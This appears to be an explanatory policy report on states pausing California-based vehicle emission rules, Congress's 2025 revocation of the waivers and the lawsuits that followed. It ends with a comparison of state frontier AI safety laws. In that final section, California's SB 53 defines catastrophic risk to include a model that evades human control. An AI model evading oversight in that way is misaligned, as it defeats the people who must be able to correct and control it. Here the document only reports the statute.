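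Washington State paused its rules on June 6, six days before President Trump signed the resolutions. Its reasons were almost entirely legal. In Washington Department of Ecology's *Ecology Director Casey Sixkiller responds to federal attempts to roll back* (2025), Sixkiller said the pause would give the state and manufacturers time to work out what the votes meant. He did not say the quotas were too hard to meet. Washington Department of Ecology's *Regulatory guidance for Advanced Clean Cars II, Advanced Clean Trucks* (2025), which gave manufacturers instructions, described them as on track to beat the requirements in nearly every category.

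Under ACC II and ACT, a manufacturer that misses its quota runs up a deficit, which it must later cover with credits. Washington suspended these deficits, which went further than promising no penalties. Manufacturers owe no credits for the paused period but can still earn them, though truck makers can do so only if they don't ration diesel trucks. For model year 2025, the state kept enforcing its earlier car rules, which Congress hadn't touched.

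While the pause lasts, Washington is also giving up some control over tailpipe emissions, in addition to electric car sales. The state normally refuses to register new vehicles without California certification. The Washington Department of Licensing's *Interpretive Statement* (2026) lets owners register cars from model year 2026 on even if the manufacturer states in its paperwork that they cannot be sold or registered in Washington or California.

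Oregon suspended the ACC II quota for model year 2026 on June 13, the day after Trump signed the congressional resolution. In *Limited Enforcement Discretion and No Penalty Justification Advanced Clean Cars II Regulation*, Feldon (2025) stressed conflicting views of what Congress had done. She did not mention rationing, the main complaint in her truck memo a month earlier.

### Where the pauses stood in late 2026

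The temporary measures have mostly lasted. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Manufacturer guidance update* extended the state's six-month pause to June 6, 2026, but Salish Current's *Washington to 'stay the course' on climate goals despite federal deregulation* (2026) reported in July that the rules were still on hold. The department still described the pause as current when it announced an event for December 3. Oregon had limited its car relief to "Model Year 2026 only", but in August *Enforcement Discretion for Model Year 2027* (Feldon, 2026) added another year and covered all three rules.

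| State | First step | Relief for trucks (ACT) | Relief for cars (ACC II) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Spring 2025 | Never adopted ACT | Rule in the code but not enforced, as of March 2026 |
| Maryland | April 4, 2025 | Model year 2027, and 2028 on conditions | Model years 2027 and 2028, on conditions |
| Massachusetts | April 14, 2025 | Model years 2025 and 2026 | Model years 2026 and 2027 |
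| Vermont | May 13, 2025 | Until December 31, 2026 | Until December 31, 2026 |
| Oregon | May 15, 2025 | Model years 2025 to 2027 | Model years 2026 and 2027 |
| Washington | June 6, 2025 | Still paused | Still paused |

### Vermont and the 35% target

ACC II set a ZEV share of 35% for model year 2026. In the third quarter of 2024, plug-in cars made up 13.7% of new sales in Vermont, but manufacturers didn't have to reach 35% through sales alone, because they could use credits to cover up to 70% of the obligation. *Advanced Clean Cars and Trucks* (O'Toole, 2025), a presentation for an association of northeastern air agencies, gives the cap on each type of credit. The caps are shares of the obligation, so a 15% cap is worth 0.15 × 35, or about 5 percentage points of sales.

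The table applies them to 10,000 new cars, on which manufacturers would owe 3,500 ZEVs.

| Type of credit | Cap, as a share of the obligation | ZEVs it replaces | ZEVs still owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars supplied to disadvantaged communities | 5% | 175 | 3,325 |
| ZEVs sold before the rule began | 15% | 525 | 2,800 |
| Credits left over from the earlier mandate | 15% | 525 | 2,275 |
| Surpluses from other joining states (pooling) | 25% | 875 | 1,400 |
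| Hydrogen fuel-cell cars | 10% | 350 | 1,050 |

The remaining 1,050 ZEVs are 10.5% of sales, which Vermont officials rounded to 11%. By that measure, the state was already ahead of the target. The previous target, for model year 2025, was also lower in practice. Manufacturers nominally owed 22%, but Inside Climate News put the real figure at about 8%.

Manufacturers had plenty of leftover credits. To carry them into ACC II, a manufacturer divides its old balance by 2.1. Subaru held about 6,500 credits in Vermont, so it would have had about 3,100 after conversion. If it sold 4,000 cars a year there, it could use only 210 in 2026 (15% of the 1,400 it would need that year) and about 1,540 in total by the end of 2030, when the allowance stops. Vermont Agency of Natural Resources' *Responses from Agency of Natural Resources to questions* (2025) concluded that every manufacturer but one had enough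 credits to use the full allowance, though the agency's published balances show that both Jaguar Land Rover and Mitsubishi had none.

The last two rows of the table are more doubtful, because few companies sell hydrogen cars and pooling requires a manufacturer to have a surplus in another joining state. No state reached 35% overall, even in the record third quarter of 2025, when California led the country with 31.5% and Colorado had 29.4%, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' lobby. Without those two types of credit, the minimum is about 23%. Buying credits from Tesla would help an individual company but not the state's total, because a purchase only moves credits between manufacturers. So 11% was the best case, and the true minimum was between 11% and 23%.

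Registrations of new battery-electric cars then fell 20% in 2025, and those of plug-in hybrids fell 28%, according to *Vehicle Sale Updates*, a presentation by the Vermont dealers' lobbyist (Cota, 2026). About one in ten new vehicles that year was a battery-electric or plug-in hybrid, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont races past 20,000 EVs on the road*. Cota puts the share at 6% for the first quarter of 2026. Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont ranks No.22 in EV market share* gives 4.76% in its headline and about 9% in its text. Both figures are below even the best-case minimum.

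The end of the federal tax credit for buyers probably caused most of Vermont's decline. Plug-in cars' share also fell nationally after the credit ended, from 9.6% in the first quarter of 2025 to 6.3% a year later. The pause may have caused some of Vermont's decline too, since manufacturers no longer had a quota to meet.

The credits would also have run down quickly. If an automaker uses every type of credit up to its cap, the minimum rises from 11% in 2026 to 15% in 2027 and 20% in 2028. It rises to 35% in 2029, when credits for early sales end, and reaches 72% in 2031.

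### Temporary relief or an unworkable schedule

State officials presented the pauses as a way to preserve the program through a bad year, and much of what they did fits that account. They left the regulations in place, let manufacturers keep earning credits, and in several states withdrew the relief from any company that rationed vehicles. Julie Moore told Vermont's legislators that the order did not direct the agency to rescind anything. Washington wasn't enforcing its truck rules but kept updating them to match California's.

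The trucking industry saw the pauses as proof that the quotas had never been achievable, while environmental advocates thought states had given in to a familiar tactic, in which manufacturers warn before each tightening of the rules that they can't comply. Vermont legislators pointed out that manufacturers had up to three years to make up a shortfall, so the state could have waited to see whether there was one. Julie Moore replied that companies would spend those years not knowing what they owed.

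On balance, the evidence suggests that the schedule for trucks was unworkable. Manufacturers were rationing diesels within months of the start, and CARB voted in May 2025 to give them three years instead of one to make up deficits. Julie Moore expected that change to delay any enforcement until at least April 2030. For cars, the evidence on the first year was more mixed. In early 2025, Vermont had reasonable grounds to expect compliance, and Washington, where about a fifth of new vehicles are zero-emission, had stronger grounds. But a state with a 10% zero-emission share in 2025 would have needed at least 35% in 2029, and there was no sign of where the additional buyers would come from.

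The joining states could not lawfully lower those quotas, which had to match California's. They could drop whole model years or wait for CARB to amend the rule, as Vermont was doing with ACT. Declining to seek penalties was faster and gave manufacturers most of the benefit of a lower quota.

Pausing penalties, unlike lowering the quota, takes away much of the reward for companies that sold more electric cars than required, because other companies buy credits only to avoid penalties. It also puts the emission cuts in doubt. According to the Vermont Climate Council's *Vermont Climate Action Plan 2025* (2025), these rules were expected to reduce climate pollution more than any other measure from the state's first climate plan.

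If the courts restored California's waivers, states that paused their rules could enforce them sooner than states that refused to adopt them. Vermont, Oregon and Washington still have the regulations and could start enforcing them without a new rulemaking. Connecticut and Maine would first have to adopt ACC II and give manufacturers two years' notice, and by then the rule would require at least 59% of new vehicles sold to be zero-emission.

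## How Congress revoked California's waivers and what the courts have said

Until 2025, a president who wanted to revoke a California waiver had to act through the EPA, which had to publish a proposal, take public comments and write a justification that opponents could challenge in court. The first Trump administration used that process in 2018, and the next administration restored the waiver. In 2025 Congress revoked three waivers in under four months, and no later EPA can undo those revocations by itself.

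### A withdrawal that lasted two and a half years

In August 2018 the EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets fuel economy standards, proposed to withdraw the part of the 2013 waiver for ACC I that covered the greenhouse gas limits and the ZEV mandate. The withdrawal became final in September 2019.

The EPA reasoned that climate change is a global problem, so California did not need its own greenhouse gas limits to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". The fuel economy agency argued that a separate federal law barred such limits anyway, because a gasoline car's carbon dioxide emissions depend on how much fuel it burns. The EPA also held that Congress had created the Section 177 opt-in for states with dirty air, which could therefore copy California's limits on smog-forming pollutants but not on greenhouse gases. That reading would have restricted the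 joining states even if California had kept its waiver.

Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen limited the effect of the withdrawal by making separate agreements with California to keep cutting emissions, partly because they had already invested in cleaner models. Under President Biden, the EPA reopened the question in April 2021 and reinstated the waiver in March 2022. The EPA doubted that it could withdraw a waiver six years after granting it, or that the 2019 decision had properly weighed conditions in California. The Clean Air Act describes how the EPA grants a waiver but not how it withdraws one, and no court ruled on the withdrawal before the EPA reversed it.

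In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, published Project 2025, a plan for the next Republican administration. It proposed that states that adopt California's standards be limited to those for ordinary pollutants, as the EPA had tried to do in 2019. It also proposed using the CRA against EPA decisions, including some that were not formally regulations. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later noted how closely the EPA's steps against California followed the plan.

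### Four months in 2025

On February 14, 2025, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin announced alongside President Trump that he would send Congress the waivers for Advanced Clean Cars II, Advanced Clean Trucks and the Omnibus low-NOx rule as "rules". Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send Congress each new rule before it takes effect. The EPA had always held that waivers were not rules and so did not fall under the act.

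Once Congress receives a rule, it generally has 60 days, not counting recesses, to act on a resolution of disapproval. In the Senate, 30 senators can pull the resolution out of committee after 20 days. Senators may debate it for no more than 10 hours and may not amend it. These limits prevent a filibuster, so the resolution needs only a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes. The 60 days start when Congress receives the rule, however old it is, so the EPA could start them in 2025 by submitting the ACT waiver it had granted in 2023.

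The Government Accountability Office (GAO), a nonpartisan agency that Congress relies on to decide what the CRA covers, asked the EPA why it had written in its notices that the act did not apply. The EPA did not explain. On March 6, GAO concluded that the waivers were not rules, the same conclusion it had reached in 2023 about an earlier waiver. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises senators on procedure, heard arguments from both sides and agreed with GAO.

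The House voted anyway, on April 30 and May 1. Several senators did not want to override the parliamentarian, so on May 21 the majority leader, John Thune, proposed applying the fast procedure to any resolution that met the CRA's formal requirements or that disapproved an action GAO had found to be a rule. GAO had found that the waivers were not rules, so the resolutions had to qualify by meeting the formal requirements. The Senate adopted Thune's proposal and could then proceed without directly deciding whether a waiver is a rule. It passed all three resolutions the next day.

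| Waiver revoked | House vote | Senate vote, May 22, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ACC II | 246–164 (May 1) | 51–44 |
| ACT | 231–191 (April 30) | 51–45 |
| Omnibus low-NOx | 225–196 (April 30) | 49–46 |

Republicans supplied nearly all the votes to revoke the waivers, but 35 House Democrats, including two from California, also voted to revoke the waiver for the car rule, ACC II. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan was the only Senate Democrat to do so. President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 118 days after Zeldin's announcement.

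### What the EPA may not approve again

The CRA's bar on reissuing disapproved rules mattered more to California than the speed of its procedure. The EPA may not reissue a disapproved rule in "substantially the same" form, or issue a new one that is substantially the same, unless Congress specifically authorizes it by law. A future president who favors California's rules therefore could not restore the three waivers the way Biden's EPA restored the 2013 waiver. Supporters would need a new act of Congress, which would normally take 60 votes in the Senate.

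The CRA does not define "substantially the same", so nobody knows how different a new rule would have to be. California might propose a ZEV mandate that stops at 60% of sales or one that starts in 2032, or it might propose only the LEV IV limits on smog-forming pollution. Most of the political objections to ACC II concerned electric cars, but Congress disapproved the whole waiver, including LEV IV, so a carmaker could argue that new limits resembling LEV IV are also barred. Howell expected opponents to challenge any later California rule that even slightly resembled a disapproved one, and to delay it for years.

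### Whether a waiver is a rule

The argument depends on the distinction between rules and orders in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act. A rule sets policy for the future, while an order settles a particular matter, which can include granting a license. The Act defines a license broadly, to include a "statutory exemption or other form of permission". The CRA uses the same definition of a rule but excludes rules of "particular applicability", meaning those addressed to an identified person or body.

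California argues that a waiver fits the definition of an order almost word for word, because it exempts one applicant from one statutory ban after the EPA has applied three fixed tests to the evidence about a specific regulation. GAO reasoned the same way, and added that even if a waiver were a rule, it would apply only to California, and the CRA excludes such rules. California could also point out that in each of the four older waivers that reached Howell's court in 2026, the EPA had written that the CRA did not apply because the decision was not a rule.

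The EPA answered in 2026 that the waivers had "prospective, national effects", because they gave the standards of California and the joining states the force of federal law and displaced the EPA's own authority. The American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), which represents refiners, argued that California's ZEV mandate would cost vehicle buyers across the country well over $100 million, enough to make the waiver a "major rule" under the CRA. It also complained that calling a waiver an order kept Congress from overturning it quickly. The EPA's conduct in 2019 gives some support to the view that waivers are rules, though proponents of that view have hardly made this argument. The agency withdrew the waiver through a formal rulemaking, which suggests that granting one may also be rulemaking.

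A waiver can have very large effects, since California and the states that adopted ACC II make up about 30% of the national car market, but those effects depend on later decisions by other governments. When the EPA granted the 2009 waiver, carmakers asked it to treat the proceeding differently from an ordinary rulemaking, and the EPA explained why it regarded the decision as an adjudication. The decision directly settled only California's rights, and any effects in other states followed from other laws. The EPA also reads the law as barring it from considering other states when it decides on a waiver, so it is hard to see how that decision could be a general policy for them.

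Howell accepted most of this reasoning in her 2026 ruling. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision that compared such cases to class actions, in which a court can decide the claims of a large group without passing a law. She also noted that an agency's procedure determines what it produces, so the EPA could not turn an order into a rule years later by renaming it. She argued that the waivers lacked national effects because only a minority of states had followed California. This was her weakest point, because that minority buys about 40% of the country's new cars.

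According to Howell, fuel industry trade groups relied in 2009 on the EPA's view that a waiver was not a rule, but by 2021 AFPM was arguing that it was.

### Whether courts may decide the question

The federal government's main defense is that Section 805 of the CRA bars courts from reviewing whether the EPA was right to treat the waivers as rules. Under that section, no "determination, finding, action, or omission under this chapter" is subject to judicial review. The EPA argued that it takes such an action when it decides something is a rule and reports it to Congress. Its lawyers added that every plaintiff in such a case has some theory of how the agency misused the act, and that Congress wrote Section 805 to keep those theories out of court.

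Howell agreed in part, holding that courts cannot review the sending of a report or what Congress does with it. But she treated the EPA's decision to reclassify an order as a rule as a separate step, taken outside the CRA, that courts may review. Otherwise, she reasoned, an agency could label anything a rule, send it to Congress and escape review of every decision that came before. The EPA relied on *Mullin v. Doe*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that broadly read a similar bar on judicial review in immigration law. Howell replied that the immigration clause covered any determination "with respect to" its subject, a wider phrase than the CRA's "under this chapter", and that it concerned judgments about conditions in foreign countries.

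Howell's separation of the two steps can be challenged, because the EPA's only reason to reclassify the waivers was to report them. The agency's lawyers argued that the report was the only step. But either the EPA had changed the waivers' legal status, which a court could review, or it had told Congress that the waivers were rules while still regarding them as orders. Howell called this an invitation to "Orwellian doublethink" and chose to assume that the agency had meant what it told Congress.

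The bar on review is a bigger obstacle to reversing the 2025 revocation, because in that case Congress has already acted. California is challenging the revocation in a federal court in Northern California, which must follow Ninth Circuit precedent. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt*, the Ninth Circuit held that passing a resolution of disapproval is itself an action under the CRA, so courts may not hear claims that passing it violated the act. Constitutional claims can still go ahead, but California's strongest argument, that a waiver is not a rule, is based on the statute.

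A broad reading of Section 805 could help California, because a future EPA could approve a waiver much like the one for ACC II and argue that no court may decide whether the two are substantially the same.

### What carmakers and fuel producers stood to gain

Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied for relief from California's rules before Congress acted, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*. The industry had been more divided in 2019, when some large companies sided with California. Even companies investing in electric cars had a reason to want relief from ACC II's quotas, since the required share was due to nearly double in four years.

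In August 2025 the truck makers Daimler, Volvo, Paccar and International sued CARB over a 2023 agreement in which they had promised to meet California's truck standards whether or not the standards survived in court. The Justice Department joined the suit on their side. The companies said California expected them to keep the promise while the federal government told them to stop complying.

Fuel producers have a simpler interest, since cars that burn less gasoline, or none, reduce their sales. AFPM and the American Petroleum Institute told Howell's court that their members would lose money as long as the waivers stayed in effect. For years it was unclear whether that loss gave them a right to sue, because California's rules directly regulate carmakers, not refiners.

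On June 20, 2025, eight days after Trump signed the resolutions, the Supreme Court ruled 7-2 in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* that fuel producers could sue over the EPA's 2022 reinstatement of the ACC I waiver. The D.C. Circuit had dismissed their claim in 2024 because they had not shown that a ruling in their favor would help them. It reasoned that carmakers need years to change their product plans, and that nothing in the record showed they would build more gasoline cars for the model years in question if the waiver disappeared. The Supreme Court reversed because it found that ending the California rules would likely relieve at least some of the producers' losses.

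In *Diamond*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the waiver was lawful. The case went back to the D.C. Circuit, which has repeatedly put it on hold at the parties' request. In March 2026 the EPA told the court that it might take further action that would make a ruling unnecessary, and three months later it sent the same waiver to Congress. *Diamond* still gives fuel producers a way to challenge future waivers in court, even when carmakers accept California's standards.

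### One revocation in a dozen places

When Trump signed the resolutions, the federal ban on state emission standards again applied to ACC II in California and in the eleven states and the District of Columbia that had copied the rule. ACT became unenforceable in the same way in ten states that had adopted it. The states' regulations stayed on the books, but their power to enforce them depended on California's waivers, so Congress did not need to mention any of these jurisdictions.

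The joining states had no waivers of their own to defend, and California's best legal argument depends on the waiver being a permission given to California alone. In the 2026 case, Howell found that California could sue partly because a federal license holder has a right to notice, and to a chance to correct any problem, before an agency starts to take the license away. A state that copied California's standard can complain about losing the use of its own regulation, but it has no procedural right in the waiver because it doesn't hold the license.

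The loss also affects air quality plans that states make years ahead. California counts the emission cuts from its vehicle rules toward federal air quality standards. A CARB official told Howell's court that replacing those cuts generally takes years, because the state has to find other measures, model their effects and write them into its plans. If a state falls short of the standards, the EPA can restrict its federal highway money. Joining states that counted on ACC II or ACT in their own plans also have to replace the lost cuts, and they have less control over the rules they could use to do it.

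The revocation also raised an immediate problem with certification, which carmakers need from CARB to sell new vehicles in California, because ACC II and the Omnibus rule had replaced the standards CARB used before. In September 2025 CARB adopted emergency regulations confirming that its earlier emission standards for cars and heavy-duty engines remained in force, so that it could keep certifying new models. Manufacturers could still choose to certify to the newer standards. The regulations did not revive ACC II's sales quota, but they left California with enforceable standards of its own.

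They did not automatically do the same for states that had adopted California's standards by copying a fixed version of its regulations. The fallback in California and the other states depended on older waivers, which Congress had not yet revoked.

### The suit by California and ten other states

California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions. The ten were every state that had adopted ACC II except Maryland. They included Vermont and Delaware, whose governors had already backed away from the rules.

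According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, the states claim that the EPA reclassified the waivers as a pretext to let Congress use the CRA where it does not apply. They also argue that the resolutions violate the separation of powers and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution doesn't give the federal government. They want the court to declare the resolutions unlawful and to cancel the EPA's submissions.

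The constitutional claims are difficult. Congress could have revoked the waivers through an ordinary law, and the resolutions, like an ordinary law, passed both chambers and received the President's signature. The states' underlying objection is that the Senate skipped the filibuster. But the filibuster is a Senate rule, and the CRA describes its fast procedure as an exercise of each chamber's power to make its own rules and change them at any time. A court that struck down the resolutions for this reason would have to tell the Senate how to run its debates, which federal courts are very reluctant to do. The states have a better chance if they can persuade the court that the executive branch broke the law by misdescribing the waivers, though even then, invalidating the EPA's reports might not invalidate the resolutions.

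Much of the first year of litigation was about who could take part in the case. In December 2025 the district court refused to let Texas and several trade groups join the federal government's side, because it expected the government to represent their interests adequately. It also turned away a group of electric vehicle companies that wanted to join the states. On July 21, 2026, the Ninth Circuit partly reversed, holding that three groups representing carmakers or dealers had a right to join. It held that six other groups had no such right because the economic harm they described was too indirect, but it told the district court to reconsider whether to admit them anyway.

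Under the decision, the companies that ACC II regulates will have their own lawyers in the case and could keep defending the revocation if a later administration stopped. As of November 2026, the court had not yet ruled on whether the revocation was lawful.

### Six more waivers in 2026

On June 12, 2026, exactly a year after Trump signed the first resolutions, the EPA announced that it had sent Congress four more waivers. Three of them underlie California's older car standards, including one that had been in effect since 2009. The fourth covers small engines such as those in lawn mowers and leaf blowers. On July 22 the agency added two more, one for large ships docked in California's ports and one for harbor craft such as tugboats.

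If Congress had revoked the three car waivers, California would have lost the standards it fell back on in 2025. Shepardson wrote that revoking them would bar California indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions. That may be slightly overstated, since the EPA had not submitted California's earliest waivers for smog-forming pollutants. But those standards are decades old, and the bar on substantially similar rules would make it hard for California to write modern ones.

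California sued on June 22, before Congress had voted on any of the four. On September 2 Howell issued a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order that lasts while the case continues. She found that California was likely to win because the EPA had given no reason for abandoning its old position and had named no law that let it reclassify an order. She barred the agency from reclassifying any more California waivers and told it to restore the earlier situation as far as it could. She did not order Congress to return or ignore the reports, and California had not asked her to. *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that in a second ruling, on September 11, she declared that the EPA had also acted improperly when it sent the two vessel waivers to Congress.

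The administration appealed on September 15. In November, Thune and other senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the injunction, arguing that Howell had usurped Congress's authority over its own rules. That argument overstates her ruling, because the injunction binds only the EPA. *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026) covers the filing and also reports that the Senate had planned to vote on some of the four June waivers in September but did not. By November, the Senate had effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure for them.

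The House voted in September to overturn the harbor craft waiver (Murray, 2026, *House Votes To End California Harbor Craft Waiver*). It also passed a resolution against the waiver for docked ships. The EPA had submitted these two vessel waivers almost six weeks after the other four, which probably explains why the Senate still had time to act on them.

| Waiver | Sent to Congress | Outcome by December 4, 2026 |
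|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas limits for cars (2009) | June 12 | No Senate vote |
| ACC I (2013) | June 12 | No Senate vote |
| Reinstatement of the ACC I waiver (2022) | June 12 | No Senate vote |
| Small engines (2025) | June 12 | No Senate vote |
| Ships at berth (2023) | July 22 | Passed the House and, on December 3, the Senate |
| Harbor craft (2025) | July 22 | Passed the House in September; Newsom's office described the Senate as having passed it too |

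On December 3 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to overturn the waiver for ships at berth. All 51 votes in favor came from Republicans, according to the official roll call reproduced in Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026). Two Republicans, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and John Curtis of Utah, voted against it, as did every Democrat and independent who took part. A day earlier the Senate had voted 51 to 48 to take up the matter, according to Incumbent's *Motion to Proceed to S.J. Res. 209* (2026).

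Newsroom America's *Congressional Review Resolution Targets EPA Decision on California Harbor Craft Rules* (2026) reported that the Senate's floor listing for December 3 included the harbor craft resolution but showed no result. The next day, Governor Gavin Newsom condemned Congress for overturning both waivers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Blasts Senate Republicans Over Vote to Overturn California Port Air Rules* (2026). A resolution of disapproval still needs the President's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, to take effect.

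Neither vessel rule is a Section 177 standard, because that section covers only motor vehicles. But the vote matters for car rules too, because the Senate used the CRA against a California waiver after a federal judge had ruled that the EPA should not have submitted it. So even if the appeals court upholds Howell's injunction, the injunction will protect California only from submissions the EPA has not yet made.

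### State authority without federal greenhouse gas standards

In February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and the 2009 finding that these gases endanger the public. It concluded that the Clean Air Act does not authorize it to regulate vehicle emissions to protect the global climate. The repeal made California's older limits more important, because carmakers can no longer satisfy them by meeting federal limits, as they had for years. The California limits rest on the three car waivers that the EPA sent to Congress that June.

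Even after the repeal, states other than California cannot write their own greenhouse gas limits for new cars. Section 209(a) forbids states to adopt "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles, and the ban does not depend on whether the EPA has a standard of its own. The EPA took this view when it proposed the repeal. A state such as Pennsylvania or Colorado can copy California's limits, but only while California has a waiver for them.

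States can reasonably counter that if the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases from cars, as the EPA now maintains, it should not stop states from regulating them. The EPA can answer that Congress wanted to spare carmakers a patchwork of state rules whatever the pollutant, and the broad wording of Section 209(a) supports that. Even if the states won this point, they would still face the federal fuel economy law, which bars state rules related to fuel economy. The first Trump administration used that law against California's greenhouse gas limits in 2019, and the law's reach is still disputed.

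The repeal also makes one part of the test for new California waivers easier to meet, since almost any greenhouse gas limit is at least as protective as having none. But it may make the consistency requirement harder to meet, because an EPA that believes Section 202(a) does not cover greenhouse gases could refuse a waiver on the ground that California's limits are inconsistent with that section. In the past the agency has treated consistency mainly as a question of feasibility, so a refusal on the new ground would probably end up in court.

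## How state frontier AI laws spread without an opt-in clause

Frontier AI laws place safety or transparency duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Congress has not preempted such state laws, so California needed no waiver when it enacted the first one in September 2025. New York, Connecticut and Illinois have since enacted their own, and none had to copy California's text, wait for a federal decision or give companies two years' notice.

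### What the four laws require

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), targets catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control.

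A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It does not let the state block a model's release.

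New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California enacted SB 53. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes SB 53 as mirroring the New York bill, which was then awaiting the governor's decision. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

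*An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) covers many AI topics in 74 pages, but only one section deals with frontier AI. That section only protects whistleblowers. Large developers must set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027, and the penalty for a violation is at most $1,000.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed on July 6, 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the audit report with redactions. The auditor checks whether the company met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could pass the audit and still release a risky model (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

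| | California | New York | Connecticut | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | October 1, 2026 | Disclosure statement January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | None | 72 hours |
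| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure statement and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | No | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1,000 | $1 million, then $3 million |

The New York and Illinois entries come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In California, New York and Illinois, the million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller developers share some of the duties.

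By early December 2026, only California's and Connecticut's laws were in force. Lawmakers in Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah had introduced bills on catastrophic risk that year, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, and the Massachusetts bill reproduced California's text. None of these bills appears to have become law. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the think tank AEI, counts frontier AI laws only in California, New York and Illinois, presumably because Connecticut's provisions are so narrow.

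### Which parties supported the laws

Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all four states, but many Republicans voted for the laws. In Illinois, only five senators, all Republicans, opposed SB 315, and the House passed it unanimously. Connecticut's Senate passed its act 32 to 4, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). Democrats held 25 of the 36 seats, so at least seven Republicans voted yes. That vote covered the whole act, so it is weak evidence of support for the frontier section. LexBlog reported that Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat who had opposed earlier attempts to regulate AI, said he would sign the act.

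California's vote was more partisan. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists two sponsors for SB 53, both Democrats, and a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. Democrats held 30 of the 40 Senate seats, so that is close to a party-line result. But an earlier roll call in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) was 13 to 0, with at least three Republicans in favor.

No state under Republican control has yet enacted a frontier AI law, but Republican-led states have regulated other kinds of AI. In the first half of 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control enacted laws on companion chatbots or something similar, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

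### What New York and Illinois kept and changed

Hochul objected that the legislature's bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version repealed the original text and replaced it with one based largely on California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the two provision by provision. New York had defined a large developer by computing power and now uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. It cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. The final act also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes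 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York still went beyond California. Its deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. Large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and pay for the law's administration. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules, including additional reporting requirements, whereas SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

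A small difference in wording between the two laws could also matter. California requires a framework that describes how a developer "approaches" ten listed topics, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Morrison Foerster treats the required frameworks as identical, and the lists of topics nearly are. But *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general framework. New York could plausibly argue that such a document isn't detailed enough for its law, though nobody has tested that argument.

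Illinois took its definitions and whistleblower clause from California's law, and its 72-hour deadline, penalties and disclosure statement from New York's. It added the annual audit and a requirement to publish risk summaries in machine-readable form.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common state-level model, whereas Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. Both are partly right, because a company that knows whether SB 53 covers its model can be fairly sure of the answer in New York and Illinois too, but it will have to track three sets of deadlines and reports.

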